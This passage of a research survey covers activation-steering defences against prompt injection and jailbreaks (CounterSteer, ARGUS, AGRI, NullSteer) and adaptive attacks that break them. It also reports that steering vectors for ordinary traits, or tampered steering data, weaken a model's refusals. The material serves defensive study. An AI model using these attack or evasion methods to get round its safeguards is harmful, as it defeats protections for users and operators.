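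Russinovich also edited the activations of generated tokens, along a direction found where the model writes the argument, but this only reduced the number of successful attacks from 5 to 4 out of 65. The search over wordings still broke 11 of the 18 examples. By the time the model writes the argument, its reasoning already contains the attacker's value, which the edit does not remove.

A gradient attack on the arguments, again using the exact steering vector, succeeded on only 1 of 52 examples, and the plain injection produced the same output on that example. Russinovich does not count this as white-box robustness, meaning resistance to an attacker who can see the model's weights and the defence. The attack tried to make the model issue the manipulated call at the start of its reply, but in all 306 successful manipulations he had observed, the model reasoned first. The attack may therefore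 have failed because the defence works or because the model doesn't issue manipulated calls without reasoning first. He repeated the attack with the call placed after the model's own reasoning, but 51 of the 52 searches stalled, so that result is also inconclusive.

The CounterSteer paper recommends combining its method with a system that tracks where each argument came from, but does not test the combination. One such system, ROPE, accepts a value for a protected argument only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named.

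### ARGUS: injections in images, video and audio

Lu and colleagues designed ARGUS for models that accept media other than text. It steers activations only when a probe detects an injection. To find the steering direction, they made two copies of an input containing a user's question and an injected instruction. They appended the correct answer to the question to one copy and the answer to the injection to the other. A linear probe could distinguish the two copies with nearly 100% accuracy at most layers.

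The probe's weight vector w gives a direction for steering, but moving along it sometimes made the model worse at answering the user. Lu and colleagues therefore trained further probes at right angles to the first and combined their directions, choosing the combination that made correct answers to the user most likely. They then fitted a probe along the combined direction, with weights w and offset b. The edit subtracts αw from the activation h, with

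α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²).

A positive value of w·h + b means that the model is following the injection, and τ is a safety margin. Suppose this value is 3, τ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 4. Then α = 1, and the edit lowers the value to −1, as the margin requires. If the value were already −2, α would be 0 and the activation would not change. For the first generated token, the edit has a fixed strength instead. After generation, another probe checks the last token, and a refusal replaces the reply if the model still seems to be following the injection.

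Lu and colleagues inserted the injected instructions as text beside images, as still frames in videos and as synthetic speech in audio clips. They compared ARGUS with fine-tuning by SecAlign's method, which uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user's instructions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with no defence, with fine-tuning and with ARGUS.

| Medium | Injected instructions carried out | Users' questions answered correctly, under attack | Users' questions answered correctly, no attack |
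|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1 / 2.3 / 0.1 | 30.9 / 41.1 / 46.3 | 49.6 / 40.7 / 49.6 |
| Video | 28.2 / 1.6 / 0.1 | 25.4 / 35.9 / 37.8 | 37.6 / 37.2 / 37.6 |
| Audio | 12.6 / 1.4 / 0.0 | 45.6 / 55.8 / 58.0 | 65.7 / 60.9 / 65.7 |

ARGUS added 3 to 6 milliseconds per input. It scored better than fine-tuning throughout, but part of its security advantage came from the final filter. Without the filter, the model carried out 4.3% of the instructions injected into images, more than the fine-tuned model did.

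The test was also narrow. Every injection told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a random string, and the attacker could not see the model's weights or adapt to the defence. Such an instruction may be much easier for a probe to detect than a false line in a bill. Russinovich tried to adapt ARGUS's rule for setting the dose to his own tests but got no valid measurement, so ARGUS and CounterSteer have no results on the same test.

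### AGRI: a probe that triggers a written warning

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AGRI, a defense that reads activations but does not edit them. Before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe scores how likely the latest tool result is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds 0.5, AGRI inserts a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning for that turn and the next three.

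The probes were trained on only a few kinds of attack and task, but across eight models they reached an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from their training data. On difficult AgentDojo cases, AGRI lowered attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b.

The gate mainly helps preserve ordinary performance. gpt-oss-20b completed 70.6% of unattacked tasks with no defence, 66.8% when the probe controlled when the passage was inserted, and 56.0% when it was inserted at every turn. Attack success was 7.0% with either version of the defence.

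Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite injections until they worked on the undefended agent. The probes still detected nearly all of the rewritten injections, but this attack was not designed to evade the probes or AGRI.

### Comparison on the same tests

Russinovich rebuilt AGRI from its published description and trained his own SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b. He compared them with CounterSteer and with four other defences:

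- CachePrune removes selected parts of the stored activations that later tokens read through attention.
- Spotlighting marks untrusted text in the prompt. Microsoft (2025) lists it among the company's own defences.
- PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are separate classifiers that delete tool output they consider suspicious.

The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b. CounterSteer's AgentDojo figures differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from a repeat run. The last column shows how many parameter manipulation examples the 24 wordings broke.

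| Defence | AgentDojo attack success (%) | Benign utility (%) | AutoDojo attack success (%) | Examples broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 100 | 67.3 | 18 of 18 |
| CounterSteer | 9.1 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 13 of 18 |
| AGRI | 6.2 | 78.0 | 14.3 | not tested |
| SecAlign | see below | 90.4 | 16.0 | 1 of 18 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 | 88.7 | 30.5 | 17 of 18 |
| Spotlighting | 42.0 | 92.5 | 58.5 | 18 of 18 |
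| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5 | 100 | 52.7 | not tested |
| PIGuard | 1.1 | 58.2 | 16.6 | not tested |

Russinovich compared the security of SecAlign and CounterSteer on AgentDojo in an older run with a shorter limit on replies. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 180 cases with SecAlign, 12 with CounterSteer and 62 with no defence. The difference between SecAlign and CounterSteer could easily be due to chance, and the two also have similar results on AutoDojo and benign utility.

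SecAlign's clear advantage is in parameter manipulation, where the search over wordings broke one example instead of 13. That one was a scoring error, because the model quoted the injected text in an email without adopting it. However, SecAlign's training data included the same styles of wording as the search, so its lead might be smaller against unfamiliar styles.

Fine-tuning with SecAlign requires training data, and the operator must then serve the changed weights. Russinovich used 8,640 pairs of replies. CounterSteer does not change the weights, but each model needs its own direction, dose search and tests, which took about 8.6 hours in total for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither method noticeably slows the agent in use.

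AGRI's results depend much more on the model. On gpt-oss-20b, it was slightly more secure than CounterSteer but lost more than twice as much benign utility. This was partly because the inserted passage led the agent to reread material, which made its context about ten times longer. Dong and colleagues found a much smaller loss on the same model, about 5% of its original performance, so some of the difference may come from the rebuilt version of AGRI or the choice of tasks.

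On Qwen3-30B, AGRI did not reduce benign utility. Ordinary AgentDojo attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against AGRI and 7.2% against CounterSteer, but AutoDojo attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time against AGRI and 18.8% against CounterSteer. In many of AGRI's failures, the probe detected the injection and AGRI inserted its warning, but the model carried out the attack anyway.

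## Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a defender can delete one of two directions from an activation, and an attacker can push the activation along one of them. The attack fails if it uses the deleted direction and succeeds otherwise. The side that chooses second always wins if it can see the other's choice.

### The order of moves

A defender who puts a fixed edit into service has chosen first, since an attacker can study the edit before acting. Tests with defence-unaware attackers reverse this order, because the researchers apply the edit after the attack, often with settings they tuned on the same kind of attack. Let e be the edit, δ the perturbation and L the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Whatever edits and perturbations the two sides can choose from,

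max over δ of min over e of L ≤ min over e of max over δ of L.

The attacker moves first on the left, and the defender moves first on the right. Moving first therefore never helps the defender. With the two directions above, a defender who would always win by moving second always loses by moving first.

The defender could instead choose at random, for each input, which of the two directions to edit. An attacker who pushes along one direction without knowing the choice then succeeds half the time. Stochastic activation pruning relies on the same idea, using random masks. But an attacker who can push along both directions at once succeeds whichever one the defender chooses, and the attack that broke stochastic activation pruning found perturbations that worked despite the random masks.

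An edit with fixed settings and a usable gradient produces a new model that PGD can attack like any other, so the edit is useful only if the new model is harder to fool than the old one. Projection can achieve that, as the two-coordinate example showed. Adversarial training pursues the same goal by generating new attacks against the current weights at every training step, so the final weights result from training on attacks built against nearly identical weights. A defender who computes an edit from a fixed set of attacked inputs does not adjust it against new attacks on the edited model.

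Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "adaptive attack". The evaluation of Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, used the term for running a set of standard attacks and reporting the worst result. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) objects that an adaptive attack must be fitted to the details of the defence. It also objects to Sabre's exclusion of attacks that use no gradients. An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss, it argues, so a defence that claims to resist this better-informed attacker must resist both kinds of attack.

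### Obfuscated gradients

An attack on a defended model can fail because no perturbation within the budget works, or because the search missed one that does. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design causes the search to fail. The loss is still high somewhere within the budget, but following the gradient does not lead there. They describe three causes and how evaluators can deal with each.

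Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose the defender rounds every coordinate of an activation to the nearest 0.5. A value of 0.9 becomes 1.0, and a tiny change to 0.9 doesn't alter the result, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. Yet a value of 0.7 would round to 0.5 instead, which may change the answer. Evaluators keep the rounding when they run the model, but compute the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged, which is accurate enough to guide the search. An on-off gate causes the same problem, and an evaluator can replace it with a steep but smooth curve.

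If a defence uses randomness, evaluators average the gradient over many runs. Other defences run a long optimisation loop on each input, and the gradient has to pass back through every round. If each round halves the gradient, about a millionth of it is left after 20 rounds. Evaluators then approximate the gradient without going through the whole loop, or restate the problem so that they search only among inputs the loop would leave unchanged.

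Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, each presented as resistant to an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the standard form kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

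They also list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. Besides single-step attacks that beat longer ones, these include:

- attacks without gradients that do better than attacks with them
- random guessing that finds perturbations the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget that brings no more success
- an unlimited budget that still leaves some images correctly classified

A defence can pass all these checks and still score well only because its gradients are obfuscated. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating the checks as sufficient proof, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the checks might not cover every case. Because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, the defender has to show that none exists.

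One defence that Croce and colleagues examined adjusts the pixels to make a classifier more confident in its original answer. Apart from rare rounding errors, this cannot change the answer, so it cannot make the classifier more robust. But it flattens the loss, which leaves many attacks with little gradient to follow and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Its developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using an attack that relies only on the model's final answers, Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% both with and without the defence.

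### Nine test-time defences

Croce and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test nine defences published between 2020 and 2022, including that one. All nine run an iterative computation on each input. Seven alter the pixels, while closed-loop control and a defence built on a neural ODE layer alter the activations. The attacker knew each defence and its weights, but not the random numbers it drew. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for closed-loop control and 8/255 for the others.

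The table gives four of the nine. The last column is the robust accuracy of the underlying model with the defence removed.

| Defence | Inference time | Reported (%) | Found (%) | Without the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

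Every defence was less robust than reported, four of them less than half as robust. The defences made inference take 2 to 518 times as long. Of the five added to adversarially trained models, four made the model less robust, by 1 to 5.5 points, and one made no difference.

AID-Purifier is a defence that can make a classifier easier to attack. It uses a second network to estimate whether an image has been attacked, then changes the pixels to lower that estimate. When Croce and colleagues attacked only the classifier and passed the images through the purifier, accuracy was 56.0%, an apparent gain of 6.7 points over the classifier alone. When they attacked the classifier and purifier together, accuracy was 43.8%, a loss of 5.5 points, because the second network gave the attacker something else to exploit.

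The overestimate for the neural ODE layer had a different cause. A neural ODE layer treats the activation as the starting point of a differential equation and outputs the solution at a later time. Its designers chose an equation with stable equilibrium points, so that a slightly perturbed activation should move back toward one. They placed the layer after the feature extractor of a classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They then tested the combined model by running AutoAttack on it directly. They also ran AutoAttack on the original classifier and fed the resulting images to the combined model.

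By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no successful perturbation. The TRADES classifier withstood the attack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the "attacked" images passed to the combined model were unaltered. AutoAttack also does not try to make the model more confident in a wrong answer once it has found one, so a small change to the model could easily reverse the error.

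Croce and colleagues instead ran an attack that maximised the loss on every image, and kept the perturbations that had not fooled the original classifier. On 1,000 images, the combined model scored 60.9% with AutoAttack's images and 52.2% with theirs. They had built both sets on the original classifier, so neither attack took the defence into account, yet the better one turned an apparent gain of 7 points into a loss of 1.7. With a larger base model, the designers had reported a rise from 66.6% to 71.3%, but Croce and colleagues found a fall to 64.2%.

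Score-based purification, which cleans the image with a generative model, gave the best result of the nine. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7% against an attacker who knew about the defence, but it made inference 176 times slower. That accuracy was also well below the 50% to 65% that adversarial training gave the stronger base models in the same study.

### ATAC and TTC

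The pattern recurred in 2025 with ATAC, which corrects CLIP's embeddings using flipped and rotated views. Su and Balogh tested it with two attacks of their own that had access to the views, the threshold and the step size. Avoid searches for a perturbation that fools CLIP without making the views drift in the same direction, so that ATAC does not apply its correction. Lure searches for one that triggers the correction but leaves the corrected embedding in the wrong class.

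Lure was the stronger. Su and Balogh report that ATAC's average robust accuracy on six datasets fell from 76.7% under defence-unaware PGD to 7.2% under Lure, and to 24.3% under Avoid. They built similar attacks for TTC, the defence that counterattacks by changing the pixels, and its accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3% under the stronger one. (Some of these averages are slightly off. Their scores for the individual datasets average 79.7% and 7.7% for ATAC, and 1.1% for TTC after the attack.)

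Avoiding the correction worked less well than triggering it. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between Avoid's aims, because raising the loss for the true label also makes the altered views drift back together. Lure has no such conflict, and they suggest that it finds perturbations that flips and rotations do little to disrupt.

Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness "nontrivial", but their attacks ran for only ten steps, and a longer search might well reduce it further. The next table uses their paper's scores, averaged over the six datasets, to compare the defence with adversarial fine-tuning at the same budget of 4/255. The defence-unaware column does not apply to the fine-tuned models because their defence is entirely in their weights.

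| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Defence-unaware attack (%) | Defence-aware attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 |
| TTC | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| TeCoA | 32.5 | n/a | 6.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | n/a | 7.6 |
| FARE | 43.8 | n/a | 3.3 |

ATAC's apparent lead of more than 70 points over fine-tuning disappears when both face an attacker who knows the defence. ATAC still leads by 13 to 25 points in clean accuracy. None of these models is usefully robust at this budget.

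Some activation edits keep more of their effect when the attacker knows about them. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce NullSteer, which adapts AlphaSteer's idea to chatbots that accept images. On MiniGPT-4, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, adversarial images succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 13.6% when the attacker was unaware of NullSteer, and 19.3% when the attacker knew the steering vectors and their strength. NullSteer therefore kept about five-sixths of its reduction in attack success against the informed attacker.

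Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer on MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, but their main results include a defence-aware attack only for MiniGPT-4. That was a favourable choice, because ASTRA held up best on MiniGPT-4, far better than on Qwen2-VL.

### Twelve defences for language models

Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives researchers a fairly reliable attack for testing image classifiers, and it takes little compute. Language models have no equivalent, because text cannot change by small amounts and changing one word can alter the reply unpredictably. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues complain that evaluators have responded by reusing old jailbreaks or running standard attacks with little compute. They think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier.

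Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and tailored an attack to each. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes new wordings and uses the results to improve them. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Earlier evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

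| Kind of defence | Examples | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 96% |
| Separate detectors | PromptGuard, PIGuard | over 90%, 71% |
| Secret test prompts | MELON | 95% |

None of the 12 defences edits activations while the model runs. The closest is Circuit Breakers, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its usual activations when it begins to produce harmful content. The attack on it succeeded every time, but because Circuit Breakers edits the weights, the study is only indirect evidence about steering. The study also shows that a low success rate for old or standard attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would fare against a determined attacker, and much of the evidence for steering consists of such rates. For example, Sheng and colleagues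 tested AlphaSteer with 200 steps of suffix search. The original search runs for 500 steps, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable even at that length.

Results for the detector PIGuard give a rough idea of how much the choice of attack matters. When Russinovich tested it with AutoDojo, 16.6% of attacks succeeded, close to CounterSteer's 17.5%. The search by Nasr and colleagues, which had access to the detector's confidence score, succeeded 71% of the time. CounterSteer has not been tested against this stronger attack. The two PIGuard tests used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

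On a subset of the defences and tasks that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Attackers who cannot see the defence

Many of the researchers who develop these edits reply that real attackers rarely know the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* justifies attacking only undefended CLIP by arguing that an attacker can download CLIP but will not know what a particular user has added to it. It notes that TTC, MAC, AOM and Defend-CLIP adopt the same setting. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, gives the same justification. TTC's developers did, however, also propose a defence-aware attack, which Su and Balogh reused.

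Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They concluded that research often assumes attackers have information they seldom have, but also that every kind of attacker they asked about fits some real system. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a real attacker who computes gradients. That is less reassuring for language models, because people and automated searches can break their defences without gradients, by reading the models' replies.

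Whether activation editing can protect a model depends on who runs it. The edit gives no protection when people run an open model on their own machines and want it to misbehave, because they can delete it. Adversarial training changes the weights, so its effect is at least present in the model they download.

If a company serves a public model with an unpublished edit, outsiders have the original weights but not the edit. But the editing methods and their recommended settings are public, so an attacker who suspects the company uses ATAC can design an attack against it. Customers can also find a working attack by trial and error. For example, attacks on MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a hidden test prompt, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

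A company that keeps its model's weights private limits its users to text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that text prompts can almost never reproduce steered activations exactly. A model with a limited vocabulary and context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of them almost never produces another. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering an open model into harmful behaviour does not show that a prompt could cause the same behaviour in a closed one. However, the theorem covers only exact matches, and a jailbreak needs only activations close enough to produce a harmful answer. The proof does not rule out a prompt that produces them.

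The condition is most realistic when the attacker gets one attempt and sees no result. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may not know which agents will read it or how their operators defend them. The same applies to someone who uploads an altered photograph to a site that filters images without telling users why it rejected them. But if the agent is a popular commercial product, the attacker can open an account and test attacks on it beforehand.

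Making attacks require more computation can also be worthwhile. Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could be a strength if it forced the attacker to use even more computation than the defender. Su and Balogh make a similar point about ATAC, which took 0.65 seconds per image to attack, more than four times as long as TTC. However, the defender has to process every image, while the attacker only has to process the altered ones. By Su and Balogh's timings, ATAC adds about four hours of processing to a million images, while an attacker could prepare a hundred in just over a minute.

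Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day, but they accept that detectors are useful for stopping careless or opportunistic attackers, as one part of a larger defence. An activation edit can be useful in the same way. Tests using attacks that were not designed to evade the edit are the relevant ones for this purpose, provided that those attacks resemble the ones it will face in use.

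## Side effects of editing activations

A steering vector built for one behaviour usually changes others too, because the directions that control different behaviours overlap. In the earlier example of steering towards refusal, the model refused a request when r̂·h, the projection of its activation on the refusal direction, exceeded 4. Adding a vector αv for some other behaviour changes the projection to

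r̂·(h + αv) = r̂·h + α(r̂·v).

The side effect on refusal is therefore α(r̂·v), which is zero only if v is perpendicular to r̂.

In that example, r̂ was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a developer who wants answers in bullet points steers along v = (1, −1) with a dose of 2. Since r̂·v = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, every projection onto r̂ falls by 0.4.

| Request | Activation | Projection before | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|
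| Harmful, asked plainly | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Harmful, in a weak jailbreak | (4.5, 2) | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| "List three benefits of yoga" | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The model still refuses the plain harmful request and answers the yoga question, but the weak jailbreak now works. A developer who tested only the first two requests would not notice the change.

The overlap in this example is small, with a cosine of −0.14 between v and r̂. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically overlap even less, with a cosine of about 0.016 in size, but steering vectors aren't random. Examples of flattery, for instance, are often also examples of going along with the user, so a vector computed from them will probably contain some compliance.

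The same arithmetic applies when an operator combines a defence with another edit. If both add a vector at the same layer, the shifts add up, and the bullet-point vector cancels part of the shift towards refusal.

### Steering for ordinary traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose nine traits with no explicit link to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and computed vectors for them. They steered each model towards and away from each trait while giving it 100 harmful requests. They sent the requests on their own and in two simple jailbreak templates, one that dictates the reply's opening sentence and one that forbids the usual refusal phrases.

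Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points on plain requests, but with the templates, steering some traits often raised the rate by more than 30 points.

The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on jailbreaks much better than the meaning of its trait did. Steering towards sycophancy made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. With the template that dictates the opening sentence, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation among the nine vectors in five of the six models. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength.

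That slope was steeper in larger models, and Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. However, the side effect also depends on the steering vector's length, which the cosine ignores. The slope may have been steeper only because the larger models had longer steering vectors.

In the real models, projecting the measured refusal direction out of each steering vector reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. If that direction were the whole cause, this should have removed nearly all of the change. In the example, it turns v into (1.12, −0.84), which leaves every projection onto the refusal direction unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that other directions also control refusal, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. A vector that opposes the measured direction may also tend to oppose the others, which would explain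 why the cosine predicts the damage so well even though removing the overlap reduces it so little.

Two of the same researchers then searched for a better direction to remove. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used gradient descent to find the direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful requests, under two constraints: the vector must still produce nearly the same trait, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests. Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the gate of that name. They tested three traits in seven attack scenarios, three of which they had not used in the search. The table gives average attack success rates.

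| Model | No steering (%) | Trait vector (%) | Refusal direction removed (%) | Learned direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk. Both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, because the search rewards any increase in refusal on harmful requests, even above the original level. But the developer has to run a separate search for each vector and needs harmful prompts to run it.

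### Steering to make a model more useful

A company might steer its own chatbot to be more helpful without giving outsiders access to the vector. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Steering Externalities*, naming the resulting loss of safety after externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on others. They built two vectors from harmless data. They computed the compliance vector from 100 ordinary instructions, using Lee and colleagues' method for their refusal vector, then reversed its sign. They built the JSON vector, meant to make a model reply in that structured data format, from 400 examples with a JSON instruction.

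Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%. But both vectors also made all three models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Llama-3-8B answered 2% of them without steering and 38.5% with the compliance vector, even though the requests were undisguised. The benefit to that model was tiny, since it had refused only 2% of harmless requests without steering.

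The compliance result is unsurprising because that vector points directly away from refusal. The JSON vector has no such connection to refusal, yet it raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack that combines several persuasion techniques, Llama-2-7B's rate was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues ran those on only 50 requests. The JSON vector added two successes in one and three in the other, which could easily be chance.

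They found that steering changes the model's predictions most in the first few words of the reply, where a model normally starts to refuse or comply. A reply that opens with a curly bracket has already passed the point where an apology would usually appear. They also report that about 60% of harmful prompts moved into the harmless region under either vector. That is weaker evidence, because they drew the region's boundary on a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that distorts distances.

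*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) examines vectors meant to stop needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a prop knife for a play. It distinguishes three kinds of specificity that such a vector should have. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, here refusing plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour even on unusual inputs such as jailbreaks.

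The study compared five ways of computing the edit on four models. To protect genuine refusals, four methods learned from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and the fifth made its vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal. The test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives safety scores out of 100 and the range of changes across the five methods.

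| Model | Plain harmful requests: score without steering | Change with steering | Jailbreaks: score without steering | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Safety on plain requests mostly held, but safety under jailbreaks fell with every method on every model. With the perpendicular vector, it fell 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which was no better than with the other methods. Goyal and Daumé III plotted one model's activations and found that jailbroken requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore does the same for disguised harmful ones. This matches the weak jailbreak in the two-coordinate example, which had little safety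 margin.

A similar pattern appeared outside safety. Steering a model to trust a supplied document over its own memory worked when the document was relevant, but also made the model easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

### Tampered steering data

People share steering vectors, and the example texts used to compute them, much as they share models. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) shows that someone can tamper with the texts so that the resulting vector also weakens refusal. The vector still has its advertised effect, such as making the model answer in Spanish, so a user who tries it on ordinary prompts sees nothing wrong. Recomputing the vector from the texts does not help, because the tampering is in the texts.

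The tests covered two models and four harmless attributes. With the tampered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean versions. A language model that screened the altered texts flagged fewer than 2% of them.

Projecting the refusal direction out of a tampered vector closed an average of 82% of the gap in attack success between the tampered and clean vectors, and changed the advertised behaviour by at most 9 points. The same operation achieved only 11% to 25% in the audit of ordinary traits. It probably worked better here because the tampering was designed to add a component along that one direction, while the clean vectors were almost perpendicular to it. An ordinary trait vector may interfere with refusal along several directions at once.

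Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attack in which the tamperer had to keep the vector's overlap with the refusal direction small enough to pass inspection. In the one case they tested, the attack recovered at most 9% of its lost effectiveness. It still relied on the refusal direction, so the test doesn't cover tampering that uses a different direction. Users can guard against both kinds of tampering by testing a downloaded vector on harmful requests as well as on its advertised task.

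### Typos and rewordings

Developers usually fit steering directions and gates on clean text, but users make typing errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with characters from neighbouring keys and compared the activations. In three model families, the activation at the mistyped token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in length. About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size. A language model judged that the user's intent was unchanged in 94.6% of the altered prompts.

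How much typos weaken a detector depends on which tokens' activations it uses. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from the activation at the last token of the user's message. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. When messages had about three common typing errors each, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. The detection rate of a probe that averaged activations over the last 16 tokens fell by less than one percentage point. When every second word had a typo, however, the rate fell by 4.5 points for the averaging probe and 6.9 for the single-token probe.

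The experiments tested probes rather than steering, but gates that read activations should have the same weakness. Suppose a gate steers when an activation's cosine with some direction exceeds 0.8. Rotating an activation 50 degrees away from that direction lowers its cosine from 1 to 0.64, so the gate does not steer. SafeSteer's classifier reads the last token, so errors there may affect it, although it combines several layers. A gate that averages over the whole prompt should be less sensitive to one typo.

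Steering without a gate avoids missed detections, but its dose may still be wrong. In the refusal example, a dose of 0.3 raised a jailbreak's projection from 2.6 to 4.1, just above the threshold of 4. If a typo had lowered the starting projection to 2.4, the same dose would have raised it only to 3.9, and the model would have answered instead of refusing.

The best remedy for a single-token probe was to add a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activation there, a few tokens after the typos. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6, while training the probe on mistyped text reduced it to 3.7. A gate could use the same method.

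Rewording a prompt also moves its activations. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions into different templates and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed. If two versions of a prompt have activations that differ by Δh, then to a first approximation

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where p is the probability of the answer and the gradient measures how strongly it responds to the activation. The difference ‖Δh‖ grew through the layers, so the models moved equivalent prompts apart instead of bringing them together. Typos usually caused larger differences than formatting errors or paraphrases did.

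Liu and Chu tested whether these differences cause the change in answers by overwriting one prompt's activation with that of its reworded version and letting the remaining layers run. On Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average gap in log-probability from 2.49 (a 12-fold difference in probability) to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 when done halfway, and 0.73 (a 2-fold difference) when done at three quarters. The gap fell in all 11 models they tested.

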